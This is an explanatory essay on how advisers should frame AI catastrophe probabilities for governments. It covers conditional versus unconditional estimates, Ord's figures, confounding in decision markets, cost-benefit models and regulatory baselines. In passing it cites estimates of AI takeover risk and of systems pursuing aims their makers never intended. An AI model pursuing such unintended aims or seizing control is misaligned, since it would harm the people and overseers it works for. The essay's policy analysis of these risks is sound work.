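# Conditional and unconditional estimates of AI risk in advice to governments

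## Two answers to the question of how large the risk is

Advisers who brief governments on artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the risk as a probability, such as a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. The meaning of that number depends on what the adviser assumes governments and companies will do. She may mean the risk if nobody does more than they do today, which is a conditional estimate, or the risk after allowing for every response she thinks might come, which is an unconditional one. The same person can hold both estimates at once, and they can differ greatly.

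In an invented example, an official asks two advisers, Hall and Novak, for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe before 2050. Hall says 20% and Novak says 13%, although they agree about how quickly AI will improve, how hard it will be to control, how governments are likely to react and how much good that would do. Hall gave the risk if governments and companies add nothing to what they already do. Novak averaged the risk over their possible responses, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Hall would also have said 13% if asked for that average. The official assumes that they disagree and perhaps writes "around 16%" in the briefing, a figure that neither adviser would give for either estimate.

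### Four kinds of estimate

Hall and Novak also agree that the risk is 12% after a modest response and 5% after a strong one. That makes three of the four kinds of estimate that appear in advice on AI.

| Estimate | What it is the chance of | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | The outcome, all things considered, with the responses the forecaster expects already counted in | 13% |
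| No-new-action | The outcome if governments and companies add nothing to what they do on a stated date | 20% |
| Policy-conditional | The outcome if a named policy is in force | 12% (modest response), 5% (strong response) |
| Capability-conditional | The outcome if AI reaches a named level of ability | None given |

A forecaster who assumes no new action still assumes that existing laws stay in force and company safety teams keep working. The forecaster also has to make many decisions about what else counts as already under way.

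Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives estimates that are conditional on policy. He describes five levels of effort against the danger that AI systems pursue aims their makers never intended. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the most ambitious, and at 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Each figure assumes its plan comes about, so an overall forecast would also require the probability of each plan.

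Capability-conditional estimates raise a different problem, because they specify how capable AI becomes but not how governments respond. One forecaster might say "If AI becomes smarter than people, there is a 20% chance of disaster" while expecting strict regulation, and another might say the same while expecting none. Either statement sounds like a warning about what happens if governments do not act.

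### What the percentage stands for

The chance of some disasters can be estimated by counting. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in an average century at about one in 1.5 million. The philosopher Toby Ord gives that figure in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), a podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020). AI has no comparable record of past catastrophes, so an estimate of AI risk is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something will happen, given what they know. If Hall calls a catastrophe 20% likely, he finds it about as credible as drawing the only black ball from a bag of five.

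A subjective estimate isn't necessarily arbitrary. Ord describes his method as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with a rough impression and adjusts it as evidence comes in. People who start with very different estimates end up close together when there is plenty of evidence, but he says there is so little on AI catastrophe that they may still disagree. His own figure is an average over a broad range of values he thinks possible.

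We can test a forecaster's calibration by checking whether, over many forecasts, the things she called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time. But a commenter on MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post about the book, notes that nobody can run this test on Ord's list of risks. The list has too few events, many of them very improbable by his own estimates and too far in the future. The next best option is to test the forecaster on other questions and hope that the skill carries over. Hall's 20% has a further problem. It applies only if governments don't act, so if they do, there will be no outcome to check it against.

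A probability also needs an outcome and a date. "Catastrophe" could mean anything from a long blackout to human extinction, so suppose that Hall and Novak both mean an event by 2050 in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. With the same beliefs, a date of 2100 would give a higher probability, or at least not a lower one, because there is more time for things to go wrong. Published estimates often specify neither the outcome nor the date. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* collects estimates of p(doom), slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. It carries a warning that they aren't strictly comparable, because they differ in what counts as doom, over what period and under what conditions.

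### Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*

Ord's estimates are among the best known in the field, and he was unusually open about the response to the risks that he had built into them. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the next hundred years at about one in six. The largest single risk is "unaligned artificial intelligence", at about one in ten. Engineered pandemics are next among the named dangers, at one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change are at one in 1,000 each.

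These are unconditional estimates. Ord writes in the book that they allow for the possibility that humanity will "get our act together" and take the risks very seriously. Had he assumed that concern and resources would stay the same, his figures "would have been substantially higher". He decided against that because he thought the higher figures would mislead by overstating the chance of a catastrophe. He compares the situation to Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but he expects people to remove one before pulling the trigger. There might just be time to remove the other as well, if they really try.

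The book doesn't put a number on "substantially higher", but Ord did in the interview. Wiblin and colleagues record his best guess for business as usual as about one in three for all existential risks together, which fits the two bullets. Ord doesn't say that AI carries a one in five risk if nobody acts. Doubling his AI figure to get that number would assume that the expected response halves every risk equally, which may not be true.

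Another reason Ord gave the interviewers for preferring the unconditional figure is that business as usual is hard to define. It could mean that effort stays at today's level or that it keeps growing at today's rate. An unconditional probability avoids this problem because it is just one's best guess at whether the event will happen. Ord admits that it is awkward in a different way, because the forecaster has to guess whether people will follow her advice.

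So Ord's one in six depends partly on a political forecast. He expected that as AI and biotechnology matured there would be near misses and signs too plain to ignore, and that people would react. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, he gave mixed evidence for this. He said that Covid had united countries for only a few months before the old divisions returned, and that subsequent spending on defence against future pandemics was weak in Britain and weaker in the United States. On AI, governments had done much more than he might have feared. Within 16 months there were American export controls on advanced chips, a declaration signed by 28 countries and the EU, and new safety institutes in two capitals. He restated his figures and said that none had changed very much.

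One in six and one in three differ by a factor of two, which is less than the error Ord allows for. He says in the book that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. MichaelA finds even that margin surprisingly narrow. The difference can still be meaningful, because many of the things that would make one in six wrong, such as AI proving far easier to control than Ord thinks, would push one in three in the same direction. The two figures differ because of how much response he expects and how well he thinks it would work, and a government has some say over both.

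Ord's 10% for AI also shows how an unconditional estimate can contain a capability-conditional one. He puts the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within the century at about 50%, which he says matches surveys of AI experts and of the public. If they do, he thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity survives and stays in charge of its future. The remaining 20%, multiplied by the 50%, gives his 10%. That 20% must already account for the response Ord expects, because the 10% is his all-things-considered figure. So, unlike Hall's 20%, it is not a no-new-action estimate.

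Splitting the estimate this way lets a reader update each part separately. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and could at least double the pace of science. If that is roughly the same threshold he used in 2020, the chance of reaching it within the century is now well above 50%, and the old 20% would give a total risk above 10%. This total is a calculation, not Ord's view. The 20% reflected what he believed in 2020 about how well people would prepare, and an earlier arrival leaves them less time to do so.

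Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also an irreversible collapse or tyranny. He said in the 2020 interview that he wasn't claiming AI was an extinction risk, since a system that went badly wrong might not aim to kill everyone. He also dates the catastrophe from when it becomes unavoidable, which could be long before anyone dies. Yet Wiblin, listing the book's figures in the same interview, describes them as chances of "causing a human extinction within the next hundred years" and doesn't mention humanity's response to the risks at that point. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord puts the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years" at about 1 in 6. A minister who read only that sentence would not know that Ord had already lowered the figure to allow for such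 a response.

It is also unclear which causes Ord's one in ten estimate covers. MichaelA could not tell from the book whether "unaligned" AI means only systems that pursue aims of their own, or also systems that faithfully obey a malicious owner, or ones that upset the nuclear balance as a side effect. This matters to a government because rules against misuse might do a lot about systems that obey a malicious owner and very little about the others. Nobody can say how far such rules would reduce the one in ten without knowing which of these risks it includes.

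### Which estimate an official needs

An official who wants to know how worried to be should ask for the unconditional estimate, which is the right one for deciding whether AI belongs on a list of national risks beside pandemics, or how much to set aside for emergencies. The estimate doesn't need to be very precise. Ord says that someone who put the AI risk at 2% instead of his 10% ought to do much the same things about it. If Novak expects the official's own ministry to be part of the response, her 13% already includes the effect of the ministry's work, so the ministry can't treat the lower number as a reason to do less.

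An official deciding whether to adopt a policy needs at least two estimates, the risk with the policy and the risk without it. The case without it is the baseline, but researchers use that word for different things, so an adviser should always name the case she means. Novak's 13% doesn't help on its own, because the official needs to know that the risk would be 5% with a strong response and 20% with no new action. Ord came close to making this comparison in 2020, when he suggested that his headline figure should perhaps be one in three, because that was roughly how much risk humanity could remove if it really tried. The estimate with the policy has to include the ways the policy might go wrong. Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but he concedes to Wiblin that one could backfire, for instance by leaving many developers just below the limit and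 ready to race once it is lifted.

Whether a risk estimate has fallen since a policy was adopted is an unreliable guide to whether the policy worked. An estimate may fall because people acted or because they learned that the danger was always smaller than they had thought, and Ord gives an example of each from climate change. Efforts to cut emissions brought them below the business-as-usual path, which lowered the risk. Separately, climate scientists narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This lowered the estimated probability of the extreme cases, although no one had changed the climate.

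An estimate can also barely change when a policy has greatly reduced the risk. Suppose governments adopt the modest response and Novak is now sure that nothing more will follow. Her estimate falls only from 13% to 12%, because she already expected something similar. But she thinks the risk would have been 20% without the policy, so by her estimate it reduced the risk by 8 percentage points. The official will learn this only by asking what the risk would be today if the policy had never existed.

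## How the numbers are related, and what a policy removes

Novak's 13% is the average of her risk estimates for each response, weighted by how likely she thinks that response is. She gives a 30% chance to no new action, 50% to a modest response and 20% to a strong one.

| Response | Response probability | Risk if it happens | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new action | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
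| Modest response | 50% | 12% | 6 points |
| Strong response | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| All together | 100% | | 13% |

This is an application of the law of total probability:

P(C) = Σ P(r) × P(C | r)

Here C is the catastrophe, r is a response, the vertical bar means "given that", and Σ means adding up the results for every response. The responses must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that might happen. Using three responses is a simplification. A forecaster can divide them as finely as she likes, and the sum works the same way.

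The unconditional estimate can change a lot without any news about AI. Suppose an election raises Novak's probability of a strong response to 50%, leaving 40% for a modest one and 10% for no new action. Her unconditional estimate falls to 9.3%, although she thinks AI is as dangerous as before and each policy works as well as before. Publishing an estimate may also change the response probabilities, which the calculation treats as fixed.

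### Different beliefs behind the same 13%

An official can't infer the value of a policy from the 13% figure, because many sets of beliefs produce the same total. Suppose two more advisers, Costa and Lind, share Novak's response probabilities. Costa thinks the danger depends on technical facts that no government can change, so he puts the risk at 13% whatever the response. Lind thinks strict rules would push AI development to secretive and careless developers, so she expects a strong response to increase the risk.

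| Adviser | No new action | Modest response | Strong response | Unconditional estimate | Removed by the strong response, against no new action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak | 20% | 12% | 5% | 13% | 15 points |
| Costa | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 0 points |
| Lind | 10% | 12% | 20% | 13% | −10 points |

Novak would urge the official to adopt the strong response, Lind would urge her not to, and Costa would tell her to save the money. But if all three send her only their unconditional estimates, she will think they agree. Likewise, Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI is not enough to calculate how much risk a particular law would remove.

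### The baseline changes the answer

Novak thinks a 5% risk would remain after the strong response. How much risk the response removes depends on what the official compares it with. It removes 15 percentage points compared with no new action, 7 compared with the modest response, and 8 compared with the expected course, for which Novak's estimate is 13%.

Her 13% already includes a 20% chance of the strong response, so comparing it with the 5% risk under that response means comparing the policy partly with itself. An official deciding whether to approve the strong response should remove that part. The other two responses contribute 12 points and have a combined probability of 80%, so the risk without the strong response is 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15%. The strong response removes 10 points from that baseline. It removes 8 points from the 13%, which is 80% of the 10, because there is an 80% chance that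 the official's approval changes which response happens. As a policy becomes more likely, the amount it removes against the expected course shrinks, reaching zero when everyone is sure that the policy will happen.

The choice of baseline also limits how much risk a policy can remove. Suppose an adviser claims that a year's pause in AI development would cut the risk by more than 10 percentage points. A colleague replies that no policy could do that much, because his own unconditional estimate is only about 10%. He is right if the cut is measured against the expected course. A risk can't fall below zero, so even a perfect policy could remove only those 10 points.

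The argument fails when the comparison is with no new action. The colleague might think that governments are equally likely to take no new action or to respond strongly, and that the risk is 18% in the first case and 2% in the second. His unconditional estimate is then 10%, even though he believes that a strong response removes 16 percentage points of risk compared with no new action. His estimate is low partly because it includes a 50% chance of a strong response.

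The less likely he thinks inaction is, the further his no-new-action estimate can rise above 10%. If he puts the probability of inaction at q, the risk given no new action can't be higher than 10% divided by q, because otherwise inaction alone would contribute more than the whole 10%. For example, a q of 50% allows a no-new-action estimate of up to 20%. If he is almost certain that nobody will do anything more, his no-new-action estimate must be close to 10%, and his argument works against both baselines.

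He can also use his 10% estimate to judge a policy that he thinks will almost certainly not happen. If he gives the pause a 5% chance, the risk without it can be at most 10% ÷ 0.95, or about 10.5%. So he can reasonably doubt that adding the pause to the course he expects would remove much more than 10 percentage points. But he can't use the same 10% to dismiss everything that governments might do, since he may already be expecting them to do a lot of it.

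### Percentage points and proportions

A briefing that describes a policy as cutting a 20% risk "by 10%" could mean an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points, to 10%, or a relative reduction of a tenth, to 18%. Novak's strong response takes the risk from 20% to 5%, an absolute reduction of 15 points and a relative reduction of three quarters.

Proportional and absolute reductions in risk can each mislead when given alone. Halving a 20% risk removes 10 percentage points, while halving a 0.2% risk removes 0.1 points, so two policies that both "halve the risk" can differ in benefit by a factor of a hundred. A small absolute reduction can sound trivial even when it is a large share of the risk. Shulman and Thornley give an example from pandemics in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Outbreaks as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk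 of 1% a year. Cutting that by 0.2 percentage points would prevent a fifth of such pandemics. This would be worth up to $32 billion a year to the United States, where the cost of Covid-19 is estimated at $16 trillion.

An official weighing a policy's benefits against its costs needs the absolute reduction in risk, because it determines how many lives the policy can be expected to save. Advisers may find it easier to agree on the relative reduction. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 2% and 20% might both accept that a safety rule would prevent a third of the catastrophes. But the rule may not work equally well in the futures they each expect. Someone who says 20% because she thinks advanced AI will be very hard to control probably also thinks an ordinary safety rule would prevent a smaller share of the catastrophes.

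### Risk given a policy and the effect of the policy

Patients in intensive care die more often than people at home because doctors send very ill people there, not because the care harms them. Similarly, governments may adopt strict AI policies mainly when AI looks dangerous. Catastrophes would then be more common where such policies exist, even if they reduce the risk.

Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or calm. In an alarming world the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a certain policy and 20% with it. In a calm world it is 4% without the policy and 2% with it. Governments react to what they see, so they adopt the policy in 80% of alarming worlds but only 10% of calm ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 worlds.

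| World | Policy | Number of worlds | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Adopted | 400 | 80 |
| Alarming | Not adopted | 100 | 30 |
| Calm | Adopted | 50 | 1 |
| Calm | Not adopted | 450 | 18 |

A catastrophe occurs in 81 of the 450 worlds where governments adopt the policy (18%) and in 48 of the 550 where they don't (8.7%). A forecaster asked for the risk if the policy passes and if it doesn't should therefore give those two percentages. An official could easily take this to mean that the policy doubles the danger.

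Yet the policy lowers the risk in both kinds of world. If every government adopted it regardless of the circumstances, there would be 100 catastrophes in the alarming worlds and 10 in the calm ones, a risk of 11%. If none did, there would be 170 catastrophes, a risk of 17%, so the policy lowers the risk by 6 percentage points. The conditional forecasts give the opposite impression because governments are more likely to adopt the policy in alarming worlds. Of the worlds with the policy, 89% are alarming, compared with 18% of the worlds without it.

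Statisticians mark the difference with a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. P(C | policy) is the chance of a catastrophe given that the policy is observed to be in force, here 18%. P(C | do(policy)) is the chance if someone imposes the policy regardless of the circumstances, here 11%. An investor who has just read that the law has passed and wants to gauge the risk needs the 18%. A minister deciding whether to pass it needs to compare 11% with 17%. If she already knows her world is alarming, she should compare 20% with 30%.

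An adviser can also make the opposite error and overstate what a policy achieves. Rival powers are more likely to sign a treaty on AI when they trust each other, and that trust might lower the risk even without a treaty. The risk given a treaty would then be low partly because of the trust, and it would be wrong to credit the whole difference to the treaty. Similarly, Greenblatt estimates the risk at 7% under his most ambitious plan and 75% under his least ambitious one, but the 68-point difference is the effect of the extra effort only if the worlds in which people make that effort are otherwise like the worlds in which they don't.

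The law of total probability requires the "observed" estimates. In the example, the policy has a 45% chance of adoption, and 45% of 18% plus 55% of 8.7% gives 12.9%, which matches the 129 catastrophes in the table. Using the "imposed" estimates of 11% and 17% instead gives 14.3%, which is wrong because governments use the policy where it does most good. So a forecaster may need two sets of conditional estimates, one to calculate the total risk and one to judge the policy.

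Novak's 20%, 12% and 5% can serve as conditional and unconditional estimates and also show how much risk a policy removes, but only because the invented example assumes that the response is unrelated to how dangerous AI turns out to be. Real forecasters often believe the two are related. Ord expects people to respond because of near misses and warning signs, which are more common when the danger is greater. Some surveys ask experts directly for the risk with and without mitigation, but an expert can still take the question to be about either conditional estimates or the policy's effect unless the wording rules one out.

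### Decision markets

Economists and computer scientists have argued about this problem for years in another setting, where people bet on what a decision will lead to. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if some event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests that they think the event is about 12% likely. The economist Robin Hanson recounts in *My Best Idea* (2026) that in April 1996 he proposed markets that would estimate the outcome of each option in a decision and so advise whoever had to choose. He calls these decision markets, or futarchy when a government uses them.

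The usual design has a separate market for each option, and the organiser refunds all trades on the options that nobody chooses. In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson asks whether moving American troops would make a war more likely. One price gives the chance of war if the troops move, another gives the chance if they stay, and the president can compare the two. In principle, an official could compare the chance of an AI catastrophe with and without a new law in the same way.

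Critics object that such prices give the "observed" kind of estimate when the official needs the "imposed" kind. If traders in the earlier example don't know whether their world is alarming or calm, but do know how governments behave, they will price a catastrophe at 18 cents with the policy and 8.7 cents without it. These prices would make the policy look harmful even though it helps in every case. In the 2022 blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight compares these markets to observational studies in medicine, which have the same weakness. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, points out that a 90% chance of A if you observe B implies nothing about the chance of A if you do B. Dynomight also found that others had made essentially the same point as early as 2015. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an earlier statement of the objection, imagines voters who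 choose the wrong president in 2016 because they let a market guide them.

Hanson had described a version of the problem himself. In his slides he calls it decision selection bias and says it arises when traders expect the decision makers to use information that the traders don't have. He thinks this is uncommon, and to avoid it he suggests letting officials and their advisers trade, making the time of the decision clear to everyone, and having the official use the prices from just before that time. If the officials know that the world is alarming, their trades will move the prices to 20 cents with the policy and 30 cents without it, which is the right comparison.

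This works only if what the officials know reaches the market before they choose. A promise to follow the market wouldn't be enough. Suppose a trader buys early in the market for the case where the policy passes. She keeps her contract only if the final prices favour the policy, and they may favour it because someone else has since learned that the danger is serious. She has to allow for that when she decides what to pay, so the connection between adoption and danger affects the price again.

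Randomising the decision removes the connection. If governments tossed a coin, they would adopt the policy in 250 alarming worlds and 250 calm ones, and the conditional risks would be 11% with the policy and 17% without it, which are the figures the minister needs. Hanson's reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, mentions that he and others have already proposed using prices conditional on a random decision. He and Dynomight disagree about how serious the problem is, as the titles of their posts show. Few governments would toss a coin over a major AI law, but they could leave a small fraction of decisions to chance and settle only the bets on those.

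Decision markets can also reward traders for lying. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010, and *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) works through an example. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a two in three chance and wind a two in five chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind, but she thinks solar has only a one in three chance. The market pays her according to how much she improves the forecast for the option the company picks.

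If she reports honestly, the forecast for solar drops below the one for wind and the company picks wind. She earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she can expect a positive score (2/9 on the scoring rule that Chen and colleagues use). An adviser who knew a lot about what would happen without an AI law, and little about what would happen with it, would have a similar reason to make the law look bad.

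Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the decision maker gives each option some chance of being chosen, even those that look worst. They acknowledge that she therefore can't always act on what she learns. Rewards for forecasts about rarely chosen options also have to be larger, because those rewards are seldom paid. Chen and colleagues' alternative is to ask a single expert to recommend an option. The decision maker can then choose without randomness, and for a broad class of preferences she can set the payment so that the expert recommends the option she would most want. But the recommendation doesn't include an estimate of how much risk the option removes.

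Some of the practical problems are easier to fix. The designs with proven incentives pay experts by a scoring formula, which is unlike ordinary trading. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a version in which people trade contracts and can expect the same payment on average as under the formula, although the spread of individual payments may differ. Hanson says that organisations have begun trials of decision markets in the last few years, after a long period when hardly any would try them.

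In a market on AI catastrophe, traders who were right about a disaster in 2050 would also have to wait decades for their money and might not live to collect it. For now, an official who wants to know what an AI policy would achieve will probably have to ask people for estimates. She should make clear that she means the risk if the government imposes the policy, whatever the circumstances.

### Putting a value on the risk removed

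Once an adviser has estimated how much risk a policy removes, an economist can compare that reduction with the policy's cost. The usual method multiplies the reduction in each person's chance of death by the number of people and by the value of a statistical life. Governments derive that value from what people will pay to slightly lower their own risk of death, or from the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

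Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new germs, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and they assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

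With a world population of under 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 of the 330 million American lives on average. At $7 million each, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

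They base the 0.1 points on a thought experiment rather than a study of what the measures would do. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and they claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and say that 0.5 points would be a better estimate. At 0.5 points, the benefits are more than five times the costs, or more than 20 times with a higher value of life and a lower discount rate. On the most cautious of these assumptions, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points.

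The same calculation can be done for the AI part alone. Shulman and Thornley think work on AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion. On their cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it reduced risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, which is a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Someone could accept this conclusion and still think AI safety research rarely works. But Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1-percentage-point reduction they expect to come from AI.

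To show that the danger is large enough to be worth reducing, they combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his estimate for full-scale nuclear war and get a risk of about 1.85% per decade. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of that. Because Ord's estimates are unconditional, the 1.85% may already include part of the benefit of these measures. This doesn't change the cost-benefit calculation, which depends only on the risk removed, but the 0.1 points should be the difference in risk between funding the package and whatever the government would otherwise do.

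The economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend specifically on AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, is unusually explicit about how far he thinks spending would reduce the danger. In his model the remaining risk after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk of extinction with no mitigation at all, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α controls how quickly money removes that share. His central case has a δ₀ of 1% over ten years and a φ of one half, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5%. He sets α so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 points. These are assumptions, and he varies them widely because nobody knows the true values.

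For this central case, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With the same starting risk, the best amount would fall to 5.9% of GDP a year if money could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and to zero if it could remove only a tenth. He also runs 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year across them, but it is zero in about a third, mostly when the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

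The spending figures in this draft, dated March 2025, look too high by Jones's own assumptions. He values a life at $10 million, so reducing the risk by 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 per person, but he assumes this costs a year's GDP, or around $85,000 per person. Even eliminating all the removable risk, which is half the total, would be worth only $50,000 per person, or about 6% of GDP a year for ten years. The model's recommended spending is more than twice that. The likely cause is that the model measures the value of life in years of income but treats spending as a share of income over a whole decade. If so, the central case doesn't justify the spending, and the simulations overstate how much is worthwhile. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

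Even after a correction, cheap safety measures may still be worth the money, because Jones's assumption about what money can achieve may be far too pessimistic. For the United States, $400 billion is about 1.4% of a year's GDP, and in his central case spending that much reduces the risk by roughly 0.005 points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of at least 0.1 points for the same money, or 20 times as much. Their package covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and they count catastrophes that fall short of extinction, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a factor of 20 in either calculation can decide whether the spending is worthwhile, and neither work has evidence from AI policy to narrow the gap.

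An official who uses a model like Jones's also risks double counting. In his model, δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation at all, not even the safety work that a no-new-action estimate includes. If the official used Novak's 13% as δ₀, she would count the expected response twice, once in the 13% and again in the model's mitigation.

Some decisions don't require a risk estimate, as Seth Baum argues in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), which he summarises for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. He says that measuring a risk is arguably important only when the answer would affect what somebody does. If an action lowers the risk and has no downside, it is a good idea whether the risk is 1% or 30%. He adds that the people who make important decisions about these risks often do so without such numbers, and may learn more from the analysis behind an estimate than from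 the estimate itself. He gives no figure for how far spending reduces the risk.

Baum also warns against quick estimates, because he finds that the easiest methods to use tend to give the poorest results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, agree that this trade-off exists, but they think researchers could easily improve both the ease of use and the results. They also say that the context in which someone estimates a risk affects which claims are appropriate.

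Most serious AI policies have a downside, such as expense, slower medical progress or more power for the state, so an official will usually need some idea of how much risk they remove. She can still save work by using Baum's test, which means calculating how large the reduction would have to be to outweigh the downside and then asking advisers whether the policy would clearly achieve more than that. For $10 billion of AI safety work, the threshold on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions is 0.0015 points, so advisers who disagree about whether the work would remove 0.01 points or 0.1 can all recommend it. If the proposal is to spend several per cent of GDP every year, the same disagreement could lead them to opposite recommendations.

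## Deciding what counts as no new action

Hall's 20% is the risk if governments and companies add nothing to what they already do, but it isn't obvious what that includes. New York, for example, has passed a law on advanced AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027. If Hall makes his estimate in October 2026, he could leave the law out because nobody has to obey it yet, or count it because it will take effect without any further decision. He also has to decide whether to assume that companies' safety work will stay the same or change as their systems improve.

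### Four meanings of "business as usual"

People use the phrase "business as usual" for at least four different cases. Suppose Hall gives an estimate for each.

| Case | What the forecaster assumes | Hall's estimate | Policy question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effort | Nobody works on making AI safe and no law restrains it | 40% | How much do all the present safeguards achieve together? |
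| Frozen practice | Companies and regulators keep doing exactly what they do on a stated date | 22% | Would today's precautions be enough for more capable AI? |
| Law as written | Laws already passed take effect on schedule and companies obey them, but otherwise change nothing | 20% | Should the legislature pass another law? |
| Government stands still | One government adds nothing, while companies and other countries keep reacting | 16% | Should this government act, given what others will probably do anyway? |

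Hall's usual 20% is the law-as-written figure, so it includes the effect of the New York law. The strong response would lower the risk to 5%, which is 15 percentage points below that baseline and 35 points below the risk with no safety effort. Most of the extra 20 points come from laws and safety teams that already exist, so an official deciding on a new law shouldn't count that reduction as an effect of the new law. The 35-point figure would be relevant if she wanted to know what the country would lose by letting all its safeguards lapse.

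If the official can act only for her own country, she should compare the response with the 16%, a difference of 11 points. This baseline is the hardest to estimate because it requires a forecast of what other governments and companies will do. It still differs from Novak's unconditional 13%, which also allows for the chance that her own government acts.

### How governments define the baseline

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, and Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is their guide. The version in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but President Trump's executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, required OMB to reinstate it. OMB did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

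Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the 2003 text of the circular with the draft of its replacement and found that both encourage agencies to use a "no-action" baseline. OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer on the 2003 version from the OMB office that reviews regulations, defines the baseline as the agency's best assessment of the world without the action, including its best forecast of changes such as population growth and market development. EPA (2017), the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for its own analysts, has almost the same definition.

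In American regulatory analysis, "no action" means that the agency takes no action while everyone else carries on, which is close to the case where the government does nothing new. Hay and Xie say an agency should consider, among other things, changes in the market, changes in other regulations and how well people comply with existing rules. The 2023 draft also made explicit that if a harm is expected to get worse over time, the baseline should get worse too. An agency assessing an AI rule on these principles couldn't assume that models will stay as capable as they are today. It would have to forecast both how dangerous AI will become and how far companies will respond without being told to.

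When a regulation mostly repeats what a statute already requires, including the statute in the baseline makes the regulation seem to do almost nothing. Leaving the statute out attributes the effects of the legislature's decision to the regulation. OIRA tells agencies to leave it out in such cases. The 2003 circular also lets an agency include the statute and assess only the parts of the regulation where it had a choice, if it can separate them out. An AI regulator could use the same distinction. If the legislature orders outside testing of advanced models and the regulator picks the tests, the benefit of testing at all is a reason for the statute, and only the added benefit of choosing stricter tests is a reason for the regulation.

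Agencies have often done this badly. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center scored the baselines in 72 American regulations from 2008 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was 2.4. Four regulations scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and another 15 scored one because the agency had asserted a baseline without evidence. Most of the 72 were ordinary regulations, for which there is far more evidence than for AI catastrophe.

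The no-action case may also need to include how others would react if a government did nothing. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ 1981) told American agencies to include others' predictable reactions in the no-action case of their environmental reviews, though the government has since withdrawn that guidance. For example, if an agency refuses permission for a railway to a site and the owner would then build a road, the no-action case includes the lorry traffic on that road. Similarly, if one country's refusal to fund AI safety research would lead companies to fund more of it themselves, that funding belongs in the no-action case.

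The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost the American government, uses a different convention. It generally assumes that current tax and spending laws will stay as they are, and that any due to expire will do so on schedule. It presents this assumption as a benchmark, not as a prediction of what Congress will do.

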